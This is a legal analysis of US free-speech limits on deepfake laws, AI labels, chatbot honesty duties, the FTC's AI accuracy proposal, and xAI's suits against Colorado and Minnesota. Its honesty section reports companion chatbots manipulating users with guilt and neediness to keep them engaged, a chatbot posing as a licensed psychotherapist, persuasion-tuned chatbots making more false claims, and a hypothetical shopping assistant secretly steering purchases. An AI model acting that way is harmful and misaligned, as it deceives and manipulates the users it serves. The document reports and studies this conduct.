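Ayers argued that Community Notes and Grok already worked as remedies. A note appears on a post once enough contributors with different viewpoints rate it helpful, and users can tap a button to have Grok explain a post. Ayers cited a study he coauthored, which found that 97 percent of a set of notes on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. Another study, of 1,810 Americans, found that trust was about 5 percentage points higher for notes that explained the error than for simple warning flags.

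Ayers searched the literature and found no study comparing how long the effects of political deepfakes last with how long those of other misinformation do, which was a serious gap in the state's evidence. Judge Mendez nevertheless relied on Alvarez in finding that deepfakes threaten elections, and on Ayers in finding that California had not shown that milder remedies were ineffective.

Ayers also analyzed the database that Alvarez had cited. After removing duplicates and broken links, he had 656 posts. He reported that 94.1 percent of them either had some form of counterspeech or fell outside California's two election deepfake laws. Separating those groups gives a less reassuring picture:

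- 406 posts (62 percent) had at least one form of counterspeech.
- 211 posts (32 percent) had none, but in his judgment the laws would not have covered them.
- 39 posts (6 percent) had none, and the laws could have covered them.

He defined counterspeech generously, counting even a single reply suggesting that a video was fake or a disclosure by the person who posted it. He also counted any explanation that X's Grok button produced when he did his analysis in 2025. He cited a December 2024 announcement for the button, but some of the posts he reproduced dated from 2023 and the summer of 2024, so voters who saw those posts at the time could not have used it.

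Ayers did not record when each correction appeared or how many viewers saw it. This undermines his finding that 99.9 percent of all views and likes went to posts that either had counterspeech or were outside the laws. If a million people watched a fake before anyone replied that it was fake, he would have counted all million views as going to a post with counterspeech. He wrote the declaration for consolidated litigation in which one plaintiff was X Corp., which runs Community Notes and offers Grok to its users.

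Still, he found that only 39 of the 250 unanswered posts were even arguably illegal under California's laws. This weakens the state's case, because a ban would have covered few of the posts that counterspeech missed. He classified the posts himself, and another reader might have found more of them realistic or damaging, but the state needed to do its own count.

### How well corrections work

The best evidence on Community Notes supports parts of both declarations. Ayers cited a study of about 285,000 notes, *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts Reduces the Sharing of False News* (Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel, 2024), which found that a note cut later reposts by about half and made the post's author 80 percent more likely to delete it. But Ayers left out the study's conclusion that notes may arrive too slowly to substantially reduce the spread of misleading posts.

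*Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and estimated how each post would have spread without one. Reposts fell by about 46 percent after a note appeared, but by about 12 percent over the whole life of a post, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Most of these posts were not deepfakes, so the figures for political deepfakes could be higher or lower.

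Grok is faster, but its answers have not always been reliable. In June 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts in which people used Grok during the war between Israel and Iran, and found that Grok gave contradictory answers about the same AI-generated footage. Newer versions may do better, but a state could fairly ask for evidence of that before relying on Grok in an election.

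Fact-checks can reduce false beliefs, so Professor Alvarez's claim that false beliefs resist correction is too strong as a general statement. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by an average of 0.59 points on a 5-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The claims tested were mostly written, though, and a vivid video might be harder to forget.

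Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested that possibility in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first saw a warning that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not eliminate it, even among people who said they believed the warning. This study is the best support so far for calling deepfakes "sticky," and it appeared after Mendez ruled. The samples were small, and judging a stranger's confession is different from choosing between candidates you already like or dislike.

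Education, which both Mendez and Judge Park in Hawaii suggested as an alternative, has some support. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared five short lessons, including written tips, visual examples and a game. The best lesson improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by 13 percentage points without making them distrust real images. Specific instruction may avoid the side effect that Ternovski and colleagues found with general warnings. But outside a study, many voters would never take the lesson. Tips for still images may also fail with video, or become useless once image generators stop making telltale mistakes.

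A state could use these studies to present a stronger case under strict scrutiny than California did, by showing that notes prevent only a small share of reposts and that a warning leaves some of the damage in place. It would still have to show that its own law works better. Under AB 2839, someone had to find the fake, sue and persuade a judge, which would rarely be faster than a Community Note. The states' argument about timing depends on how much a ban or a court order reduces a deepfake's spread and how well any correction works in the last two days before a vote, but no study appears to have measured either.

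Under *Central Hudson*, a state would not have to prove that corrections fail. It could probably justify punishing sellers for using fake endorsements with evidence that such fakes deceive many people and that corrections reach only some of them. If the endorsements were misleading, the state might not need even that evidence.

### Whether viewers see labels and believe them

AI labels can inform viewers only if they appear on the posts. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Among posts found by searching for sensitive subjects, such as "war" and "flood," they identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14, or 33 percent, carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in their sample had a median of 160,000 views.

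In September they also made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to the four platforms. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable marks that the researchers could detect, yet the platforms labeled only 36 of the 59 uploads. The platforms also removed many of the marks, so someone who downloaded a file and posted it elsewhere could pass on a fake with no metadata to identify it. About 40 percent of Instagram's labels and 18 percent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open, so viewers can easily miss them.

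The samples were small. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most realistic fakes, which most need labels. The test came only weeks after the EU's labeling duties took effect, so later results may be better.

In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reported in October that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame the missing labels on the patchwork of state laws, so many of the unlabeled videos were probably legal.

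People who see a label usually believe it, but the label may not make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short argument about a policy. Some participants read that an AI model had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference to that shift.

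*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result from a British survey experiment with 3,861 adults, who were drawn at random from the population rather than from volunteers. Those who saw an AI label on an article about a proposed policy thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported the policy just as much as other readers did.

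Both experiments used written arguments, which can be sound whoever wrote them. A label on a fabricated confession could have a larger effect because it warns viewers that the confession may not have happened. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that such a label would help but not undo all the damage.

How these findings affect a law under *Central Hudson* depends on the purpose the state gives for it. A visible label directly serves the purpose of telling people how a company's system made an image, but the evidence that labels stop people from being influenced is weak. Companies could also use the British result to argue against labels under either *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*. They could say that a true statement about AI misleads readers into doubting accurate content, and so burdens speech more than one would expect from its neutral wording.

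### Unlabeled fakes and labeled candidates

Labeling some fakes can make the others more believable. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed this with written headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one experiment, people who saw no warnings said they would consider sharing about 30 percent of the false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some of them, the figure fell to 16 percent for those but rose to 36 percent for the false headlines without warnings. People apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

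Rijsbosch and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that AI labels can have the same effect on unlabeled misleading AI content. If two-thirds of deepfakes on sensitive subjects have no label, this side effect could cancel much of the benefit of labeling. No study has estimated the net effect across a whole platform.

Labels can also hurt candidates who comply with labeling laws. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) showed about 1,000 Americans political ads for invented candidates, some with the AI disclaimers that state laws prescribe. Viewers thought less of candidates whose ads carried a disclaimer. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the candidate who made the ad and did not protect the target. The effect might be smaller in real campaigns, where voters already know something about most major candidates.

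Some of that penalty is legitimate, since voters may reasonably hold it against a candidate who fabricates a video of an opponent. But a broad law like Tennessee's would attach the same stigma to harmless ads. Combined with the implied truth effect, that stigma could make an honest campaign look less trustworthy than a dishonest one that ignored the law.

Under strict scrutiny, that finding is evidence that a label burdens speech and that the law misses the speakers who cause the most harm. A state could reduce the burden by requiring labels only on ads that fabricate speech or conduct, but it would then have to decide which ads qualify. The penalty would matter less under the milder test in *Citizens United*, because a notice that names an unpopular sponsor can also reduce support for an advertiser.

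Nobody has yet shown whether AI labels change votes in a real election. The 2026 midterms may offer a way to find out, since some states required labels on AI ads and others did not. Researchers could compare how similar ads performed in the two groups of states, although campaigns may have avoided running AI ads where labels were required.

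## Whether government can require a model to be honest

Honesty duties go further than labels and regulate what a chatbot tells its user. The mildest requires the chatbot to disclose that it is software, and the broadest would forbid it to say anything false. If courts decide that a chatbot's answers are not speech, a legislature could impose almost any of these duties. Otherwise, each duty must pass a First Amendment test.

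### Saying that it is an AI

California's 2018 bot law prohibits concealing that an account is a bot only if the aim is to deceive someone about a message's content in order to win a sale or a vote. Disclosing that the account is a bot is a complete defense. The provision on sales is fairly safe from a free speech challenge because it covers only misleading commercial speech, but the provision on votes is less secure because it covers political speech. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned that someone wrongly accused of running a bot might have to give up their anonymity to prove that a human wrote the posts.

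California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a relationship with the user. The operator must clearly notify users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York requires a notice to users of any age at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, even if no one is confused. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using AI if a customer clearly asks.

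These notices are good candidates for the lenient *Zauderer* test, because nobody disputes that the chatbot is software. The reminder to take a break is a slightly weaker candidate, since it is advice from the state and not a fact about the product. Companies have shown little interest in challenging the basic notice on free-speech grounds. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the bias provisions of Colorado's AI Act violate free speech, but it objects to the Act's notice that a user is talking to an AI because the rule would apply outside Colorado.

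It is less clear whether the notices help. When Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, the app already displayed a warning that everything its characters said was made up.

### Claiming to hold a license

Megan Garcia's complaint over her son's death alleged that one of the app's chatbots had presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems and their advertising from using words or letters that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. Nevada bars AI providers from representing that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

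A false claim to a license is close to the lies that every opinion in *Alvarez* would let a state punish. The patient relies on it, often pays for the service, and can be hurt by bad advice. Kennedy's plurality also accepted laws against impersonating government officers, and a state has a similar interest in keeping its licenses meaningful. The difficult cases involve role-play. A user who asks for a scene with a television doctor knows that the doctor isn't real, so a court would probably read these laws to cover only claims that a reasonable user could believe.

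Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban applies even if no one is deceived. After *Chiles v. Salazar*, Illinois can't assume that a court will treat talk therapy as conduct rather than speech. But its law doesn't favor one viewpoint over another in what a therapist may say, which is the reason Colorado's law failed.

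### Contradicting the company's own advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, explains that the agency must show a material misrepresentation or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers, but need not find a customer who was actually fooled.

The FTC has already applied this rule to AI products. According to the agency, DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC said independent testing found it only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Neither case raised a serious First Amendment question, because both concerned misleading advertising.

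This makes the duty strong but limited. It holds a company to its own promises, much as SB 53 does for frontier developers' statements about risk, so it does little to constrain a company that promises nothing about accuracy. It also applies only to commerce. TechFreedom (2026) notes that when the FTC banned certain impersonations in 2024, it left out those "not material to a commercial transaction," such as political ones.

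### Manipulating users

A chatbot can manipulate someone without saying anything false. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with guilt, neediness or another emotional tactic. In their experiments, such replies made people up to 14 times more likely to keep engaging after saying goodbye.

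The EU's AI Act forbids manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. A narrower Texas law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes.

Even the Texas approach has a constitutional problem. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged suicidal strangers to kill themselves. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide but struck down its ban on encouraging or advising it. The court did not accept his deceit as a reason to deny the speech protection. A company whose model produced similar words would try to use the same First Amendment defense, at least where courts treat a model's output as speech.

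A general ban on manipulation would be even harder to defend, because preachers, charities and campaign managers also appeal to guilt and fear. A rule about particular tactics in particular settings would be easier to defend. For example, if a chatbot pleads with a customer not to cancel a paid subscription, a legislature can regulate that plea as a sales practice because it is part of a sale.

### What happens to accuracy when chatbots persuade

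Persuasion by itself is not a harm the law can punish, but two large studies published in December 2025 suggest that making chatbots more persuasive can also make them less accurate.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, then checked more than 466,000 factual claims from the conversations using an AI system with web search, whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive generally made them less accurate. On average, about 16 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with about 30 percent in the setup designed to be most persuasive. Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts was one of the most persuasive instructions,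 but it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent for one version of GPT-4o.

The other study, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, involved almost 6,000 people before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbots arguing for a candidate moved that candidate's American opponents by a few points on a 100-point scale, and Canadians and Poles by considerably more. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

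A legislature could cite these results as evidence of a real problem, but they leave the same gap in proof of causation that hurt California in *Brown*. The British study linked persuasion to the number of factual claims a chatbot made, but did not establish that false claims changed more minds than true ones. The chatbots in both studies were also following instructions to persuade. A campaign that ran such a chatbot would be a political speaker with full First Amendment rights, and an accuracy rule that mostly affected one side's chatbots would be open to challenge as viewpoint discrimination.

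Ordinary chatbots make mistakes without such instructions. In a 2025 study for the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them. Newer models may do better.

### A general duty to tell the truth

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for a broad duty. They preferred a standard of truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, to one of honesty, which means saying what one believes. Outsiders can check whether a statement is false without looking inside the model, but it is difficult to find out what a model believes, or whether it believes anything.

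"Truthful AI" proposes requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods," statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. The duty would cover assertions, not fiction, and would be stricter than the rules for people, who can usually be wrong without breaking the law. Some institutions would test systems before release, and others would rule on disputed statements afterward.

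Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell were more concerned with small errors. *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024) describes "careless speech," answers that sound authoritative but contain inaccuracies, omit context or lack sources. One such answer may hurt nobody, but Wachter and her colleagues think millions of them will slowly damage science, education and shared knowledge. They found that European law imposes truth-telling duties only on certain professions and sectors. They proposed a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech through open and democratic processes, so that companies would not decide alone what counts as true.

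Both proposals conflict with *Alvarez*, because the plurality demanded proof of a causal link and the harm from careless speech is as diffuse as the harm from lies about medals. Negligence is a familiar standard in defamation law, but there it protects an identifiable person whose reputation has suffered. U.S. law does not make people liable for carelessly getting the date of a historical event wrong.

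The larger objection is that someone must decide what is true. Evans and colleagues themselves warned that a politically captured institution could use truthfulness standards for censorship or propaganda. Defenders of an honesty requirement can fairly reply that most questions people ask a chatbot have settled answers. But a regulator would also decide which questions are settled, and the answer can change within months. In early 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, and in May it stopped. A company can reverse such a policy quickly, whereas a person punished under a law would have to appeal.

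A later dispute between Colorado and the federal government is a clearer example. A lender's AI model might score applicants from some groups lower because it learned from decades of lending records. Colorado's legislature viewed such a result as discrimination that the developer should try to prevent, but the Trump administration viewed it as an accurate output that the state wanted the developer to falsify.

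### The government as buyer

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that a model should not favor. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. A vendor that loses its contract over a violation may have to pay for removing the model.

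The order's requirement would almost certainly fail as viewpoint discrimination if it regulated private companies. It is much safer legally as a purchasing rule, since the government can choose what its own tools produce, just as it can choose the wording of its pamphlets. The order relies on this distinction, stating that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace.

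The First Amendment also limits the government when it is a buyer. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not require groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition reached beyond the funded program. An agency can demand a model that follows its specifications, but it probably could not refuse to deal with a company because the company's public version has a different political slant. However, a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for all customers, and the government's preferences would then reach the public without any law that a user could challenge.

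### The FTC as regulator

Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, shifted the focus from government purchasing to regulation. It created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its authority over deceptive practices overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

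The FTC missed that deadline by more than three months. On July 1, 2026, it announced a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the commissioners had approved 2–0 (FTC, 2026). Comments closed on July 31. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance (law firm BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026), but companies still read one as a list of what might get them sued.

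Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give users accurate answers.
2. A company that secretly steers a system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, breaks that promise and deceives its customers.
3. Obeying a state law is no excuse.
4. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with the FTC Act, so federal law overrides it.

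The proposal is less of an honesty duty than its title suggests, because it targets hidden purposes and most false answers have none. A model that invents a court case because of technical limitations does not violate it, although a company that understates how often this happens might. It also permits blocking illegal content, according to Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm.

A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The disclosure would have to be clear, conspicuous and repeated, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). Arnold & Porter adds that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

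Requiring a model to be honest is partly ordinary consumer protection. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticizes other elements of the proposal but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a system pursues goals they would not expect. For example, a shopping assistant might secretly favor products whose makers pay a commission, and no First Amendment doctrine protects that secrecy.

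Ideological steering raises different problems. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models and what "accurate" means for them. Every developer shapes its model's answers after the initial training, so there is no untouched, accurate version for ideology to distort. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would decide which outputs are accurate enough, and would judge them by viewpoint. The FTC's own example, a hypothetical developer that distorts facts to correct "historical injustices," supports that criticism because the phrase points to one side of American politics.

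The FTC would probably answer that it is only policing misleading commercial claims. That argument works if a company has advertised its model as neutral. It is much weaker when the promise is implied, because the FTC would be attributing a promise to the company and then punishing the company for breaking it. Requiring disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that considers its model fair would have to tell users repeatedly that the model puts other goals ahead of accuracy. That statement is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, so *Zauderer* would not support the requirement.

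The claim to override state law is also doubtful. EPIC (2026), the privacy group that supported California's AB 2839, argues that complying with a consumer-protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC lacks authority to displace state laws in this way. A company could also obey both governments if a state required a change in a model's outputs and let the company disclose the change publicly.

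### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It required developers of AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." That term included unlawful differences in outcomes between groups, even unintended ones, but not the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Developers also had to disclose how they tested for bias and reduced it. Each violation could cost $20,000.

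xAI sued on April 9, making several free-speech claims:

- Every choice in designing its model Grok is expressive, and the duty of care would force the company to change Grok's message.
- Users would lose their right to receive Grok's unaltered answers.
- The law discriminates by viewpoint, because it forbids some unequal outcomes and exempts others that the state prefers.
- The bias disclosures are compelled speech outside *Zauderer*, because they are not commercial and because experts disagree about what counts as bias and how to measure it.

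The last claim is the strongest, because a developer can't describe its efforts against "algorithmic discrimination" without adopting somebody's definition of the term, whereas it can count its datasets without taking a position on racial justice. As a less restrictive alternative, xAI also suggested that Colorado test the models itself and publish the results.

The claim about outputs is weaker because it treats everything Grok produces alike. An essay on affirmative action is speech, but a score that a bank uses to reject a loan is part of the bank's decision, and civil-rights law has long regulated such decisions even though people make them with words and numbers. ACLU (2026) similarly argued in its comment on the FTC proposal that only some uses of AI models are protected speech. The exemption for diversity is a real difficulty for Colorado, but it concerns whom a business recruits more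 than what a model outputs.

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's press release relies on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and objects to both the duty to prevent unintended disparities and the exemption for diversity. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that the department's complaint also called the disclosures compelled speech.

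The federal government has good reason not to endorse xAI's broader theory. In its complaint, xAI describes its design choices as part of a "viewpoint-driven philosophy" and says that rival developers have other values. If that makes the choices protected speech, the First Amendment protects a developer who steers a model to the left as fully as it protects xAI, and the FTC's proposal would face strict scrutiny. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites *Brown* and *Moody* against the proposal, and xAI cites both decisions against Colorado.

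No judge ruled on these arguments before Colorado changed its law. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state. xAI would wait to request a preliminary injunction until the state had adopted rules under the Act or its replacement, and Colorado would not penalize violations until two weeks after a decision on that request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

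The replacement, SB 26-189, followed in May. It dropped the heavier governance requirements and focused on notifying consumers, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. In its July proposal, the FTC objects that the revised law could still make developers liable when their customers discriminate, which might lead developers to alter outputs.

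The suit and the federal pressure changed Colorado's policy but set no precedent. In August, the Justice Department went on to back xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

### Which duties would survive

The *Zauderer* test applies only to compelled disclosures, so the government cannot use it to defend a ban on something a chatbot says. The table is based on the assumption that outputs have some First Amendment protection.

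| Duty | *Zauderer* test | Intermediate scrutiny, including *Central Hudson* | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI | Survives | Survives | Uncertain; best if limited to users who would be misled |
| Do not claim a professional license | Does not apply | Survives | Probably survives if a reasonable user would believe the claim |
| Do not contradict the company's advertising | Does not apply | Survives, because misleading commercial speech is unprotected | Would rarely apply |
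| Disclose ideological steering, as the FTC proposes | Fails | Survives only if the company advertised neutrality | Fails |
| Do not manipulate users | Does not apply | May survive for defined sales tactics | Fails unless tied to fraud or a specific, serious harm |
| Do not state falsehoods | Does not apply | May survive for facts about the product being sold | Fails |

A duty of accuracy might still survive strict scrutiny if it covered only facts that the government itself sets, such as the date of an election or the address of a polling place. Officials would not have to judge a disputed question, because the correct answer is whatever the election office has published. *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* makes even this narrow duty risky in the Eighth Circuit. A state could reduce the risk by requiring chatbots to link to the official election page whenever someone asks how to vote,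 without regulating the rest of the answer.

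## What an AI company or platform must know before it is liable

Any law against false or abusive content has to settle how much the defendant must have known. Under strict liability, a company is liable whenever its system produces forbidden content, however hard it tried to prevent it. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, while recklessness requires proof that someone consciously ignored a substantial risk. The choice matters especially for generative AI, because a popular system produces huge numbers of images and answers that no employee sees.

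### Booksellers, newspapers and threats

A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in his shop, even if he did not know what was in it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Eleazar Smith's conviction under that rule. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection, but a bookseller who could be jailed for a book he hadn't read would stock only those he had inspected. He could not inspect every book, so customers would lose access to lawful ones too.

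*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) extended this concern to civil damages. An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery city commissioner over errors in a civil rights advertisement. The newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the knowledge themselves. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's maker does not know that an answer is false merely because the truth was somewhere in the training data.

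Private people who sue for defamation usually need to prove only negligence, but under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) a state may not hold the defendant liable without any fault.

The newest of these decisions, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), concerned a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Colorado had convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court required proof that he was at least reckless about whether she would take them as threats. Justice Kagan explained that people who are unsure what the law forbids will avoid lawful speech too, so the law must leave some harmful speech unpunished to avoid deterring them.

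Product law has no such knowledge requirement, so whether a judge finds a statute constitutional can depend on whether the judge sees an image generator as a product or a publisher.

### Minnesota's nudification law

In June 2024, Jessica Guistolise learned that a man she had trusted for 20 years had used a family photo to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Guistolise and two of the other women testified for a bill against software that makes such images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Only one legislator voted against the bill, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026.

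The statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service. The owner must not nudify an image for a user or "allow" a user to do so with the service. An image or video counts as nudified if:

- it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show
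- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person

The law exempts services that require a user's own technical skill, such as conventional photo-editing software. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

The statute does not require proof that the company knew about the image or failed to take precautions. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool makes and edits pictures, calculated that 100,000 images could cost it $50 billion, at the maximum of $500,000 each. A judge could order far less, but a company deciding whether to offer a tool has to consider the worst case, particularly if nothing it does can rule out a violation.

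A court could narrow the law by reading "allow" to require that the company knew of the misuse or did too little to stop it. That reading would not easily fit the separate ban on nudifying an image for a user, which an image generator arguably does whenever it produces such an image from a prompt.

### *xAI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. As Carmenaty (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*, the company called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech."

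xAI's overbreadth argument depends partly on the law's definition of an intimate part, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. xAI says the law could therefore apply to images of shirtless men and people in swimwear. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes one of xAI's examples, an AI image of the politicians Pritzker and Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects that the law has no exception for consent or for images with political, medical or artistic value.

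In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments. He was most troubled that the law has no exception for consent, unlike many other laws on intimate images. He also stressed that a company could owe the penalty even if it had tried to prevent the image, which might discourage it from offering the technology at all. Still, he said nobody disputes that a state may forbid sexual images of children.

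#### The state's defense

Minnesota first responded that xAI had no speech of its own at stake because Grok Imagine is a tool and the law regulates what the tool can do. The state also argued that xAI could not assert its users' rights, since the company forbids nudification and has sued a user over it. The second argument does not account for users who want to make lawful pictures that a company worried about liability would block.

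The state argued that the law was not overbroad because people could still make the same images by other means. An adult could take a nude picture of herself, for example, and a satirist could use Photoshop to put a politician's head on a strongman's body. The state added that parody is exempt anyway because the law covers only realistic images. That claim is too broad, because the statute's test is whether the body looks like the person's own, not whether the scene looks real. A viewer who knows that an image of two governors sumo wrestling is fake might well believe that the thighs in it are theirs.

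The state spent only a paragraph on strict liability, replying that xAI "cannot play the proverbial ostrich" because the company clearly knows how to identify and count illegal uses of its product. By xAI's own figures, it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children.

Those figures are strong evidence of fault, so it is odd to use them to defend a law that doesn't require fault. They show that xAI knew people were misusing Grok, but not that it knew about any particular image before Grok made it. Recklessness might not require knowledge of particular images. A jury could find a company reckless if the company knew its tool was producing abusive images in bulk and left the feature on without serious safeguards.

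The state also cited *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright claims against companies that distributed file-sharing software. It quoted the Court's point that suing the distributor may be the only practical remedy when countless users break the law. That argument is persuasive here because the state says more than half of victims do not know who made the images. But the *Grokster* companies faced liability because the evidence suggested they had distributed the software to promote infringement.

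*Smith v. California* is a closer precedent and favors xAI. The state could distinguish it in two ways. First, Smith faced a criminal charge, whereas Minnesota imposes civil penalties, although *Sullivan* shows that large civil awards can also deter speech. Second, a bookseller would have had to read every book, but xAI has admitted that it can selectively switch off this kind of image editing. It remains unclear how many lawful pictures a cautious filter would block along with the abusive ones, because neither side has produced good figures.

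A fault requirement would barely hinder Minnesota's cases against the worst offenders. Some apps advertise with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want," so proving what their owners knew would be easy. Cases against general-purpose tools would be harder because the state would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act already requires fault for people who publish such images, and it requires platforms to act only after a request. When the Justice Department backed xAI in August, it contrasted Minnesota's law with federal law, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026).

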